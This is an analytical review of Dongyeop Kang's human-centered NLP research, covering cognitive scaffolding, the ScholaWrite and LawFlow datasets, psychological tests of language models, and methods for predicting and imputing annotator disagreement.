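# Dongyeop Kang on human-centered language AI and modeling diverse users

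## What Kang argues and how his agenda developed

Dongyeop Kang is a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyze and produce human language. He received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 and spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 he moved to Minnesota and founded the Minnesota NLP group, the first NLP group in the department according to the university's *Dongyeop Kang Earns McKnight Land-Grant Professorship* (2026).

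Most of his work concerns language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Kang calls his approach human-centered or human-centric NLP, meaning NLP in which the people who use the systems or feel their effects shape the data, models and tests. People influence a model long before anyone chats with it, because annotators label texts, for example as offensive or polite, and researchers train and test models on those labels. When annotators disagree, researchers usually keep only the most common answer, the majority label. If three of five annotators call a post offensive and two do not, the dataset lists it as offensive and omits the two dissenting answers. A soft label keeps the whole distribution, here 60 percent offensive and 40 percent not.

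Kang uses two terms of his own. Cognitive alignment means bringing how a model plans, reasons and judges closer to how people do. Cognitive scaffolding means training models on records of human thinking over time, such as the keystrokes behind a draft, as well as on finished texts. He also uses a term shared with other researchers, pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with differing values and perspectives instead of one assumed average person.

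### Extending human thinking

Kang's central premise is that AI "should extend and enhance human cognition", as he writes in his technical research statement, *AI as Thinking Partners* (revised March 2026). He wants systems that support an expert's reasoning, lighten the mental load of a task and adapt to what each person is trying to do. For general readers he calls this "human-centered amplification" and contrasts it with automation. In a non-technical piece, also titled *AI as Thinking Partners* (2025), he argues that progress will come from fitting the technology more closely to how people think, and that "bigger and better models" will not drive the next stage of AI.

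Kang doubts size because language models learn by predicting the next word of finished texts. A good research paper takes months of planning, drafting, discarding and revising, and the printed version holds little trace of that process. Kang argues that next-word prediction therefore leaves a gap in complex planning and long pieces of writing. More finished text would not obviously close the gap, because it too would leave out most of the process. He also objects that most tests set models short, isolated tasks, so a high score doesn't show how a model would handle several weeks of a lawyer's or a scientist's work.

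Kang's argument combines a claim about what models can do with a claim about what they are for, and only the first depends on the state of the technology. In November 2025 he told general readers that systems like ChatGPT "cannot truly reason, weigh alternatives, or grasp the intentions behind communication", which is hard to defend as a description of late-2026 models. In his March 2026 technical statement he wrote more mildly that models "still struggle" with long, iterative, self-reflective reasoning, though the different audience may explain some of the change. The claim about purpose can still hold as models improve. For example, a lawyer responsible for a piece of advice has reason to want a system that shows its steps and leaves the decision open, however capable it is.

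Kang sees value in some kinds of scaling. He says that repeated rounds of revision while a model is in use, a form of test-time scaling, produce better text. In March 2026 he reported an experiment in choosing training data for AI agents. His group selected about 1,000 records of agents at work from roughly 200,000, favoring those with branching, refinement and informative failures. He writes that training on this small set can beat the standard method of generating many attempts and keeping the best, but he gives no scores. If the result holds up, it favors careful selection over volume. However, the records came from AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether records of human thinking would have the same effect.

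### The three parts of the agenda

In *Human-centric NLP in Era of Large Language Models*, slides dated April 2024 for his Minnesota course, Kang divided the agenda into cognitive scaffolding, expert-level AI and societal alignment.

Kang grouped under "cognitive scaffolding" projects that collect signals of how people think and use them to shape models. These signals included readers' eye movements, preferences between pairs of texts, the way human writers structure a discourse, and annotators' marks on the words that make a sentence such as "May I nominate you?" sound polite. He also listed conversations among simulated agents, which fit the heading loosely because the agents are language models. He told students that high-quality human data is the key ingredient, and that machine-generated data helps but has its own artifacts and biases.

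To develop expert-level AI, Kang proposed to study how experts write and think at work, build interactive tools for them, and write harder tests based on what they know. He drew on Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 theory, which divides writing into planning, translating ideas into text, and revising. He set this beside a messier picture of practice, in which writers let a draft rest, go back for more research or take in a colleague's comments. He also planned a benchmark called ExpertBench, which would collect the skills that whole professions need, such as search, summarization, knowledge synthesis and negotiation for lawyers, and communication and presentation for teachers. He meant to gather this material both by asking experts directly and by having AI agents assemble chains of tasks with little expert help.

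Societal alignment includes people with no particular expertise. Kang told the class that human disagreement is "essential to inclusive AI" but hard to detect and model. His group had already published studies on predicting annotator disagreement, and later in 2024 he co-founded a workshop on pluralistic alignment. The slides also sort values by level, with correctness and conciseness under the model, safety and fairness under people, and privacy and employment under the community. He expected that everyone would soon have a personalized assistant, which would make controlling several competing values at once a serious social problem.

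The parts of Kang's agenda are connected by the idea that models should learn from people. On an early slide he describes AI that learns from "human cognition, societal values, and expert skills". In later statements he arranges the same material as a sequence in which researchers collect data on human thinking, build models from it, test the models against people, and then design systems for experts and for society. A single project can serve more than one part. Kang classed a 2023 study of preferences between texts as cognitive scaffolding in the slides, and in 2025 he also cited it as a method for modeling disagreement between individuals.

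### From averaged opinions to thinking partners

The emphasis of Kang's agenda has changed. In April 2023, in the University of Minnesota's *Meet the Faculty* (2023), his main complaint was that developers train models to aggregate "billions of people's opinions into one answer". He wanted models to suit their users, so that a system talking to a child would use less technical language. He also said that current models treat disagreement as an outlier and filter it out, and he wanted them to take on a distribution of opinions instead. These are separate problems, because a model could learn to speak simply to children and still give every child the majority's opinion. Kang described his work on helping people revise drafts in the same interview, but he did not yet speak of cognition.

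By August 2025, Kang was framing his whole agenda around cognition. The title of Kang (2025), *Cognitively-aligned AI for Experts, People, and Society*, gave three audiences equal weight, and he described the premise as "supporting expert reasoning, fostering societal values, and accommodating diverse individual goals". By November the title was *AI as Thinking Partners: Supporting Expert Cognitive Workflow with AI*. In that month's technical version, he replaced "fostering societal values" with "reducing cognitive burdens" but kept the section on pluralistic alignment almost word for word.

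Kang's non-technical statement from the same month is narrower. He divides it into two parts, on collecting experts' workflows and on building assistants for experts, and mentions neither annotators nor disagreement. He kept the subject in the technical version, so the omission doesn't show that he had dropped it. The University of Minnesota's page *Dongyeop Kang* lists his 2026 award under the same title, so the narrower text may be partly based on an application for that award.

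Pluralism soon returned to Kang's agenda in a stronger role. In November 2025 he opened the section on pluralism by complaining that AI collapses many viewpoints into a generalized "average", then called for technology that encourages diversity. In the February 2026 version he added a sentence between these points, saying that because "cognition itself is pluralistic", alignment is "a core requirement of cognitively aligned AI" rather than an add-on. He repeated the sentence unchanged in March.

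That sentence fixes a weakness in the agenda. A program to bring models closer to "human thinking" raises the question of whose thinking, and until then Kang had treated the variety of people mainly as a matter of fairness to society. Now he treats it as a fact about human thinking itself, which is what he wants models to learn. If people plan and judge in different ways, a model that matches their average does not match any particular person. But Kang did not introduce new methods along with this claim. The projects he cites in that section are the same ones he cited in November, and they deal mostly with labels, opinions and value conflicts. Two people can hold opposite opinions and reason toward them in much the same way, or share an opinion and reach it by different reasoning. Evidence of varied opinions therefore does not by itself establish that people think in different ways, as his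 sentence implies.

Kang tightened the definition of cognitive scaffolding in the same winter. In 2025 it covered any case of models learning from human cognition. Since February 2026 it has meant the systematic use of "temporally grounded human cognitive traces" as training signals, that is, records that follow thinking as it unfolds. An annotator's mark on a polite word is human data, but it has no time dimension, so parts of the 2024 collection fit the new definition poorly. The months of keystrokes in his group's ScholaWrite dataset fit it well, as do the lawyers' workflows in LawFlow. (Kang also uses "scaffolding" in the older educational sense, for the support a tool gives a person who is learning a job.)

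### Kang and the wider movement

In the March 2026 interview, Kang told the university that his vision in 2021 was "nowhere near the mainstream" of NLP research. He said it was never easy to convince other AI researchers that human-centered work "goes beyond simple scaling," and that needing collaborators from other disciplines made the lab's early years hard. Halfway through his ten-year plan, he described the results as preliminary and thought the field was beginning to recognize the direction.

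This is one researcher's memory of how he was received, but it agrees with what others said at the time. Diyi Yang, who teaches a course on human-centered NLP at Stanford, called the topic "new and emerging" in Stanford HAI's *Diyi Yang* (2023). She defined it as putting human needs and preferences ahead of a sole focus on technological capability, at every stage from framing a task to deployment. She asked questions close to Kang's about whose preferences models learn from and which ones developers should follow when users disagree. As an example of harm, she noted that systems that detect hate speech are more likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive.

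Three years later, the movement is larger. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford survey that Yang co-wrote with more than fifty others. It argues that developers must address human concerns throughout a model's development, not only in a cursory late stage of training, and that they still rarely put people at the center. The survey starts with the groups a system involves or affects: data workers, developers, users, and people who never use it but live with its results, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with AI. Kang starts with the user's mind, which gives him a more specific research program, with keystrokes and eye movements to measure, but mostly leaves out the people the user's work affects, such as a lawyer's client or a scientist's reader.

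### The risks Kang names

Kang's warnings follow from the same view of AI as a partner in thinking. In the technical statements from August 2025 onward, he warns of over-trust and over-reliance, reasoning by shortcut, and growing polarization among experts. His most specific concern is junior lawyers. Practicing lawyers told his group that generative AI already improves juniors' work, but that checking its output takes real mental effort, especially for people with little experience. The workers who gain most from the tool are therefore among those least able to catch its mistakes, and Kang writes that without support they risk being sidelined. He proposes tools that build juniors' skills and train them to examine AI output critically. In the non-technical statement, he adds that companies have begun giving AI the tasks of entry-level employees and have frozen hiring for those roles.

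In the 2024 slides, Kang had already cautioned that any intelligent interface can create a "false sense of clarity", an idea he takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A fluent suggestion can make an expert scientist of any age feel that a question is settled and stop thinking about it. This risk is awkward for Kang's own program, because a tool that lightens a writer's mental load may also remove effort the writer needs to judge well. His answer, that designers must build interfaces with care, does little to solve the problem.

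Kang's concern for society at large is that systems that fail to reflect diversity risk amplifying "monolithic and biased perspectives, increasing polarization". He does not explain how uniform outputs would increase polarization, and at first the two seem to conflict. One possible reading is that people who never find their own views in a system's answers come to distrust both the system and the people whose views it does reflect. Kang gives no measurements of either effect in the statements.

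The sources consulted contain no statement by Kang on catastrophic risk from AI. In *University of Minnesota legal automation benchmark*, Open Philanthropy lists a $74,132 grant for his work on testing models at legal tasks under its own heading of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

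## Learning from how experts work, and testing models against human thinking

Kang wants to train models on records of human thinking, but a finished text is a poor record of it. Many computer scientists write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which text after a percent sign does not print, so authors leave notes to themselves there. *ScholaWrite* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a writer starts with a hidden note to cover the background on language models in writing. The writer turns the note into a rough sentence saying that the models aided people in many writing tasks, then changes "aided" to "assisted" and adds revision and story generation as examples. The printed paper contains only the last version, so a model trained on it gets no evidence of the note, the rough sentence or the change of word.

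In Flower and Hayes's theory, writers move between the stages of writing in no fixed order. A writer who is polishing a paragraph, for example, may find that the argument fails and go back to planning. Kang's group first tried to record this movement for *Decoding the End-to-end Writing Trajectory in Scholarly Manuscripts* (2023), using short research plans that people wrote in 30-minute sessions. Those sessions were too short to include a week's reading or a co-author's objections, so the group went on to record the writing of whole papers.

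Such records are relevant to three questions that Kang's statements tend not to separate: whether a model performs well, producing good text or sound legal advice; whether it works as people do, with similar detours and changes of plan; and whether it helps people think, so that a scientist or lawyer reasons better with it. Success at one does not guarantee the others. For example, a chess program can beat every human player without choosing its moves as a human does, and a player who copies those moves may learn nothing.

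### Four months of keystrokes

For ScholaWrite, Wang and colleagues recruited ten graduate students in computer science who were preparing papers for AI and NLP conferences. From November 2023 to February 2024, the students wrote in Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, while a browser extension logged their typing. The dataset covers five papers, which the students' teams later posted as preprints. Earlier datasets mostly compared successive public versions of a paper, so they missed everything a writer tried and dropped between versions.

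Annotators then moved along a timeline of the edits, marked each stretch that belonged together, such as a clause or sentence, and chose its purpose from a menu. For example, they labeled a correction of "expct" to "aspect" as "fluency". To build the menu, the annotators first coded edits from two of the papers independently and settled their disagreements in discussions with a cognitive linguist. The final menu had 15 intentions, grouped under planning, implementation and revision.

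On a sample of about 1,000 keystrokes, the annotators' agreement was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives common labels more weight. That is respectable for such a subtle judgment, but the labels are still the annotators' interpretations of what a writer was doing, and the entries contain no account from the writer.

Planning makes up about 10 percent of the labeled changes, implementation 65 percent and revision 25 percent. The small share for planning probably reflects the method, since keystrokes don't capture ideas that writers work out away from the keyboard. The sequence of labels supports Flower and Hayes. After making a change for clarity, the writers most often produced new text next (35 percent of the time). They added new text throughout the four months but corrected numbers and equations mostly in the middle and later stages.

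Wang and colleagues count 61,504 labeled changes in the dataset. Le, Wang and colleagues (2026) report nearly 62,000 edits in *ScholaWrite*, the version that appeared at the ACL conference in July. In August 2025 Kang gave a figure of 63,000 keystrokes, about 2 percent higher, and did not explain the difference.

### What the trained models wrote

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-8B, a small open model from Meta, by training it further on the students' edits. In one kind of task, a model had to predict the writer's next intention. An assistant needs to do this because a writer who is still sketching ideas has little use for grammar corrections. In the other kind, which they call iterative self-writing, the model built a text from scratch through repeated writing actions, as a person would.

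Three human evaluators compared texts from the trained model with texts from the same Llama model without the extra training. All three preferred the latter for fluency, coherence and even human-likeness.

This is hard to reconcile with Kang's own summary. In March 2026 he wrote, citing ScholaWrite, that models trained on end-to-end writing data show "more human-aligned dynamics and improved writing quality". Wang and colleagues also describe the trained model's final text as high in linguistic quality. Three evaluators are a small panel, but their verdict doesn't support the claim that the training improved the text. Le and colleagues are more careful in the 2026 abstract, where they say the fine-tuned models align better with human writing workflows but don't claim that they write better prose.

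The training therefore seems to have made the model's sequence of activities more like a person's but made its text seem less human. One possible reason is that the log records half-revised sentences and typing errors, and a small model may learn to reproduce these along with the habit of fixing them. A larger model or more data might give better results. For now, the best evidence for cognitive scaffolding in writing concerns the process, since readers judged the text to be worse after the training.

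Kang's next dataset should capture more of what happens away from the keyboard. He describes a project to follow scientists in several fields for a year, collecting keystrokes, screen recordings, meeting notes and video from XR glasses (wearable displays with cameras). The work is at an early stage. Le's *ScholaWrite2.0* reports a pilot in which three researchers each recorded two sessions of one to two hours. The new labels separate what a researcher is doing, why, and how it fits into the larger project.

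### Law students and models on the same cases

*LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025), funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to law. The participants were law students, although the paper's full title refers to lawyers' thought processes. They played lawyers advising a client who wanted to set up a small business, and computer science students played the clients. The law students questioned the client, recommended a type of company, and drafted an operating agreement, the contract that sets out how a company's owners will run it. One of the law students had written the scenarios from anonymized cases at a legal clinic.

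The students worked in a web tool that logged their notes, searches, templates and drafting. They tagged each action with a step from a plan that senior law faculty and students helped develop, and they could add their reasons. LawFlow therefore includes the participants' own account of their actions, which ScholaWrite lacks. Sessions lasted 101 minutes on average. The group ran 20 scenarios and analyzed the ten most recent.

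The models were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Das and colleagues gave them the same scenarios and asked them to choose their next steps one at a time. The models did not carry out the steps, and any conversation with the client was hypothetical.

| Following the same expert plan | Law students | Models |
|---|---|---|
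| Loops back to earlier tasks | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Average visits to a step | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Moves between parts of the job | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Share of planned steps carried out | 53% | 77% |

The students skipped almost half of the plan and kept returning to the rest. The paper gives their average number of loops as 17.5 in its text but 13.4 in its table, and either figure is very different from the models'. The students also differed a great deal from one another, with a standard deviation of 16.2 loops.

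Das and colleagues describe the models as rigid and exhaustive, which fits o1 much better than DeepSeek-R1. In every scenario, o1 went through the main parts of the job in the planned order. It covered 85 percent of the tax steps, although most of the cases raised few tax issues. R1 covered 19 percent of those steps, while the students covered 39 percent. R1 also carried out a smaller share of the plan than the students did in three of the five parts of the job, so the finding that models work through every branch applies only to o1.

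The setup may also have produced some of the difference. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the models' straight path may partly come from the prompts. The missing client matters too, because a model that generates both sides of the conversation is less likely to meet a surprise that makes it turn back. A student who hears halfway through an interview that the client has a silent partner, for example, must rethink the company's structure.

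A rigid process did not always produce a worse document. A law professor evaluated two agreements and, in one case, preferred a language model's draft to the student's. The professor found it clearer and more complete, and noted that it provided for children, which the student had neglected to do. Two agreements are too few to rank models against students, but they show that a model can work very differently from a person and still perform well.

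### Whether an assistant should copy people

Kang has written that the people in LawFlow acted spontaneously, "sometimes repeating inefficient steps". An assistant that imitated them faithfully would waste time on the same steps. LawFlow, which Kang co-authored, instead proposes combining the strengths of the lawyer and the AI. The lawyer sketches three to six main goals, and the AI expands each one into a checklist that may include cases the lawyer overlooked. The lawyer then keeps or deletes the additions. When a new fact comes up, the lawyer rearranges the tasks and the AI adjusts the steps that depend on them. During drafting, the AI comments on the text but rewrites it only when asked.

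The proposal fits what the law students asked for, which was help finding gaps early, while they were taking notes and questioning the client, and a reviewer once they were drafting. It also fits how a model performed as a reviewer. One of the model's comments criticized a student's agreement for leaving out operational details, which both the professor and the student said belonged in other documents. Another pointed out that a clause on transferring a member's share gave no way to value the share, and the professor agreed that this was a real problem. A lawyer who can tell which comment is valid benefits from having both, but a beginner might not be able to, and Kang most wants to protect beginners.

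His answer makes cognitive scaffolding harder to carry out. A model trained on records of people at work learns to reproduce whatever they did, useful or not. To keep only the good habits, someone has to separate loops that show sound judgment, such as going back because the client has revealed a new partner, from slips, such as going back because of a forgotten question. LawFlow's figures include both kinds of loop and do not show which of them improved the agreement.

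The same problem affects a monitor that Das and colleagues built to flag unusual steps. They trained a small Llama model on eight of the students' workflows and had it score how surprising each new step was. It rated about 68 percent of the AI models' steps as typical, and a jump from identifying contract clauses to asking standard tax questions as far off track. Das and colleagues intend a flag as a reason to look again, not as an error. That caution is needed because, with eight examples, a step may look odd only because no student happened to take it. They also found that students handled similar cases in different and equally valid ways.

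### Psychological tests for language models

Kang's other method is to give models the tests that psychologists give people. In August 2025 he described CogBench, a framework still in development that covers selective attention, working memory, reasoning and reading comprehension. Experiments in cognitive science give detailed results but are often small. Kang plans to work with cognitive scientists to collect human data in controlled experiments, and to compare people and models on a larger scale.

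Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. Repeating a phone number takes only storage, but saying it backwards takes working memory. Executive functioning is the control people have over their own thinking. In a common test of rule switching, a person learns to sort cards by color, and then the examiner starts accepting only sorting by shape, without warning. Someone with good control notices the change and starts sorting by shape.

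In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), De Langis, Park and colleagues, including Kang, tested language models on tasks adapted from five classic experiments. The models had strong short-term memory but were notably weaker at manipulating what they held in it. They also adapted poorly to changed demands and struggled to suppress automatic responses. The researchers conclude that reasoning models often do not yet fully make up for such deficits, though they may in the future.

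Researchers outside the group have found a similar weakness with the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and must answer "blue". This takes effort because people read automatically. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o was right 91 percent of the time on very short lists of words and 15 percent of the time on lists of 40. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two stronger models from 2025, also failed almost completely on longer lists. Patel, one of the researchers, explains in PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* that the team wanted to know whether models have the parts of human attention, including executive control.

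These tests show most clearly that models do not work as people do. It is less certain whether the weakness harms professional work. It could cause errors when a contract gives an ordinary word a special meaning and the reader has to suppress the usual one for 60 pages. But a model can also get around a weakness by writing a small program or keeping notes. A low Stroop score is a reason to test models on real contracts, because the score alone cannot show whether they make such errors there.

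In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models from the GPT-4 era and earlier judge one another's answers. The models showed signs of bias, such as preferring their own answers, in about 40 percent of comparisons. Their rankings overlapped with people's by 44 percent on average.

### Expert performance in late 2026

Kang's March 2026 claim that models still struggle with long, iterative reasoning is about performance, and newer results count against it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The work required the model to choose an experiment,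 interpret the result and choose again, which is the kind of iterative expert reasoning Kang had in mind, so his claim no longer holds as a general statement about models.

It may still hold for some professions. An AI experiment returns a result that a model can use. In law, a client may not know what they want, and a poor operating agreement may cause no trouble until the owners have a dispute. But Kang's evidence from law comes from o1 and R1, which are nearly two years old. Someone would have to repeat LawFlow with current models and a live client to find out whether the gap remains.

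The *TasteVal* result also weakens one argument for collecting human process data. If models can plan research better than experts, imitating experts' keystrokes seems less necessary for making models capable. The stronger argument is that an assistant needs to understand the person it is working with. A system that can choose a better experiment than a scientist may still interrupt at the wrong moment or hand over a conclusion the scientist cannot defend.

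The group has little evidence on whether AI helps people think. Kang writes that human-AI collaborative editing "consistently outperforms either working alone", but he is describing the quality of the text. LawFlow recorded students and models separately, so it shows what students wanted from an assistant but not how using one affected them. A direct test would give some students an assistant, then take it away and ask all the students to explain why the client should form one kind of company rather than another. The ScholaWrite 2.0 pilot is a smaller step in that direction. Its three researchers wrote reflections on their goals, difficulties and attitudes to AI tools, and the group plans to look for points where the AI's responses differed from what people expected.

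## Predicting how different people will judge a text

Kang wants developers to treat disagreement between annotators as information instead of noise. To do this, they need to know which texts divide people and which people hold which view. Most datasets make this hard because each annotator labels only a small share of the texts. Kang's group has tried to predict disagreement from a text and its annotators' backgrounds, and to guess the labels that annotators never gave.

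### Measuring disagreement

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) define disagreement as 1 minus the share of annotators who chose the most common answer. Their example is the statement "It's okay to have abortion", from a dataset of social norms. Three of five annotators called it "controversial", one called it a "common belief" and one chose "people occasionally think this", so disagreement is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. A simpler yes/no version records only whether anyone dissented.

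The formula doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. The two dissenters on abortion lean in opposite directions, but the score would be the same if both had chosen "common belief".

The wording of the question also affects what the disagreement scores measure. The annotators in this dataset estimated how many other people would agree with a statement. If all five had answered "controversial", disagreement would be zero, even though they all thought the public was divided. In the study's other main dataset, of social media posts, annotators judged whether a post could be considered "offensive to anyone", and a person can find a joke harmless and still answer yes. The scores therefore partly measure disagreement about how other people would react.

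Anyone reusing the data will also find that its scale differs from the formula's. With three annotators per post, the formula can give only 0, 1/3 or 2/3, but the scores in Wan, Kim and Kang's *SBIC Disagreement*, the released version of the offensiveness data, are 0, 0.5 and 1. The group seems to have divided the number of dissenters by two, the maximum possible with three annotators, instead of by three.

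### Adding the annotators' backgrounds

To predict these scores, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to produce a number for each text. Training reduced the squared difference between that number and the actual disagreement. They tried this on five datasets, which also covered ethical dilemmas, restaurant reviews and the politeness of requests on Wikipedia.

Only the offensiveness and social-norms datasets included the annotators' demographics, which the group put in front of the text as a short profile, such as "age: 22, politics: liberal, race: white, gender: woman". In the group version, the model received each text once with the profiles of all its annotators, while in the individual version it received a separate copy for each annotator with only that annotator's profile.

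In the table, F1 measures how well a model puts texts in the right disagreement category, on a scale from 0 to 100. Error is the average squared gap between predicted and actual values, so lower is better. The ranges cover two ways of wording the profiles.

| Input to the predictor | Offensiveness: F1 | Offensiveness: error | Social norms: F1 | Social norms: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
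| Text and all annotators' profiles | 64.6–65.4 | 0.086–0.087 | 14.6–16.9 | 0.065–0.073 |
| Text and one annotator's profile | 85.6 | 0.033 | 48.8–50.7 | 0.009 |

Individual profiles greatly improved both measures on the offensiveness dataset. On the social norms dataset, they cut the typical error from about 0.24 to 0.09 but did not improve F1. Group profiles did not help on either dataset.

This pattern is odd if the gain comes from demographics. The group version contains every profile in the individual version, so it should help at least as much, unless a small model handles the longer input poorly. The individual version also repeats each text three or five times with the same disagreement score, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this "oversampling" may explain part of the gain.

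Repetition would be a more serious problem if copies of one text fell in both the training data and the test data, because the model could then reproduce the score from training instead of predicting it. If a researcher assigned rows at random, with 80 percent for training, a test row for a post with three annotators would have a 96 percent chance of having at least one other copy of the post in the training data.

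Wan and colleagues do not explain in the paper or the code repository's README how they divided the rows. According to a copy of the documentation for *Social Bias Frames*, the original offensiveness dataset, its curators kept all annotations of a post in the same split. If Wan and colleagues kept that division, no post appeared in more than one split, but if they divided the rows again, many posts may have.

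Another result also suggests that the content of the profiles mattered little. On social norms, adding only the annotator's race, gender, age or education to the text gave an error of 0.008 or 0.009, about the same as adding the full profile. Wan and colleagues found, using a tool that marks the words behind a prediction, that the predictor used demographics. But they did not report a control that repeats each text with a random profile or none. Until someone runs that control with all copies of a text on the same side of the split, the jump from 66.0 to 85.6 is weak evidence that demographics predict disagreement.

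### Simulating 140 annotators

Annotators may disagree because a text is divisive or because of who happened to label it. To separate these causes, Wan and colleagues combined four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges into 140 artificial profiles. They sampled about 600 texts from each of the two datasets and ran the trained predictor on every pairing of text and profile. They attributed disagreement to the annotators if the predictions for a text varied widely across profiles, and to the text itself if the predictions stayed close together.

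For the social norm "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family," the real annotators had a disagreement score of 0.5, but the average prediction across the artificial profiles was 0.04. Wan and colleagues interpret such outliers as cases where different annotators would have produced a different result. That is plausible for such a mild statement, but the predictor may also be wrong, and they did not recruit new annotators to check.

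The training method makes the simulation harder to trust. In the individual version, every annotator's copy of a text has the same disagreement score, so the model learns to predict the same score for every profile. Stable predictions across the 140 profiles may reflect this training more than the text itself.

The simulation also includes kinds of people who were scarce in the training data. Of the annotators who labeled social norms, 89 percent were white and all were recorded as men or women. Ten of the 140 simulated profiles describe white men and women, and predictions for the other 130 draw on the remaining 11 percent of annotators. Half the profiles describe transgender or non-binary people, of whom that dataset had none, so the predictor has to extrapolate from other people to simulate, for example, an older non-binary Native Hawaiian annotator. The profiles also leave out politics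 and education, which the training data included.

Wan and colleagues suggest using such predictions to save money. A dataset's creators could assign one or two annotators to a text with low predicted disagreement, and five or more to a text likely to divide people. This would direct effort to the difficult cases, but it would also hide some of the predictor's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that everyone will accept a joke, and only one person labels it, the dataset will not show the disagreement.

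### What demographics say about a person

In the offensiveness dataset, 82 percent of annotators were white and 4 percent were Black. If Black readers recognize an insult that white readers tend to miss, a majority vote of these annotators will usually label it inoffensive. Recording annotators' demographics at least lets researchers see the imbalance and recruit more people to correct it.

Demographics may not predict what a particular person will think, even when groups differ on average. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another find a post offensive. The difference could matter a great deal to a platform with millions of users. But a model that guesses a person's answer from their group will be wrong for 40 percent of the first group and half of the second.

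Demographic groups do not always differ in how they label text. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared annotations by gender in four benchmark datasets, some of them quite subjective, and found largely no statistically significant differences. Beliefs may matter more than demographics, and two people of the same race, gender and age can hold completely different ones. Wan and colleagues cite a finding by Maarten Sap's group that annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic.

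Even large language models fine-tuned to predict individuals' ratings mostly learn about specific people and pick up little from demographics. A detailed demographic profile can improve a model's predictions even if demographics explain nothing, because the profile can identify a single person. In the public preview of *SBIC Disagreement*, five rows have the profile of a 30-year-old Black woman with moderately liberal politics, and all five come from the same worker. A model trained on these rows could learn her habits and appear to have learned how women like her judge posts. If it then applied those habits to other Black women, it would be stereotyping them based on one person's ratings.

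This demographic detail also creates a privacy risk, since someone who knows an annotator might recognize her from her age, race and politics and then read her judgments. Wan and colleagues urge care in collecting such information and warn that systems trained on it may develop new biases toward demographic groups. Their predictions were much worse when they used demographics without the text, and they caution that this approach could wrongly suggest that people in a group hold the same opinion whatever the text.

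### Filling in the missing labels

A person's earlier answers are a more direct guide to their opinions. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) represents annotations as a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. The offensiveness table has 45,223 rows and 304 columns but only three labels per row, so about 99 percent of its cells are empty. Imputation fills the empty cells with predictions.

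The idea resembles film recommendation. If two annotators have given the same labels to the same posts, one person's label on a new post helps predict the other's. The group tried three methods. Two were forms of matrix factorization, which represents each annotator and each text as a short list of numbers and combines the lists to predict a label. The more accurate of the two, neural collaborative filtering, combines them with a neural network. It uses only the labels and not the text itself, so it can't predict reactions to a post that nobody has labeled. The third method fed the text into a language model with a separate output for each annotator.

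Lowmanstone and colleagues hid 5 percent of the labels and checked the predictions against them. Neural collaborative filtering did best on four of six datasets, and the method that uses the text did best on the other two, which cover offensiveness and hate speech. On politeness, where labels run from 1 to 25, the best method was typically off by 3.7 points.

Filling the tables by neural collaborative filtering lowered the variance of the labels in every dataset. A likely reason is that a model trained to keep its errors small predicts middling labels when uncertain. For one social norm, both matrix methods greatly overestimated how many annotators would choose the middle label. The table was meant to include everyone's view, but filling it in made people look more alike than they were. This is close to the averaging that Kang objects to, even though each annotator still has a column.

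Disagreement with the majority rose on politeness and offensiveness, even though variance fell. This can happen because variance measures how far apart the labels are, while the disagreement rate counts everyone outside the majority. If annotators give a request 12, 13 and 14 out of 25, the variance is low, but most of them still count as disagreeing.

The extra labels did not improve the training data. Lowmanstone and colleagues trained a model on the original and filled versions of three datasets. With labels from neural collaborative filtering, the model's F1 for predicting the majority's politeness label fell from 0.38 to 0.22. F1 fell by less than 0.01 on hate speech and did not change on social norms. Predictions for individual annotators were generally no better or slightly worse.

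The model also performed worst on the texts annotators disagreed about most, which is where individual predictions matter most. On politeness, even with the original data, its F1 for individual annotators was 0.48 on texts with little disagreement and 0.19 on the most contested ones. A model can do well by learning the common answer when annotators mostly agree, but it needs information about each person when they disagree.

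Imputation helped in one setting. Lowmanstone and colleagues took the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to predict one hidden label for each person. The prompt contained up to 30 of the person's real labels, 30 imputed ones, or both.

| Dataset | F1 with real labels | F1 with imputed labels | F1 with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
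| Social norms, larger set | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Social norms, smaller set | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Offensiveness | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Politeness | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Imputed labels led to higher scores than real ones on five of the six datasets, but only the first two gains are large. With 30 people in each test, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about three percentage points, so the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 mean little. The scores also come from whichever prompt wording worked best in each condition, which tends to inflate all of them.

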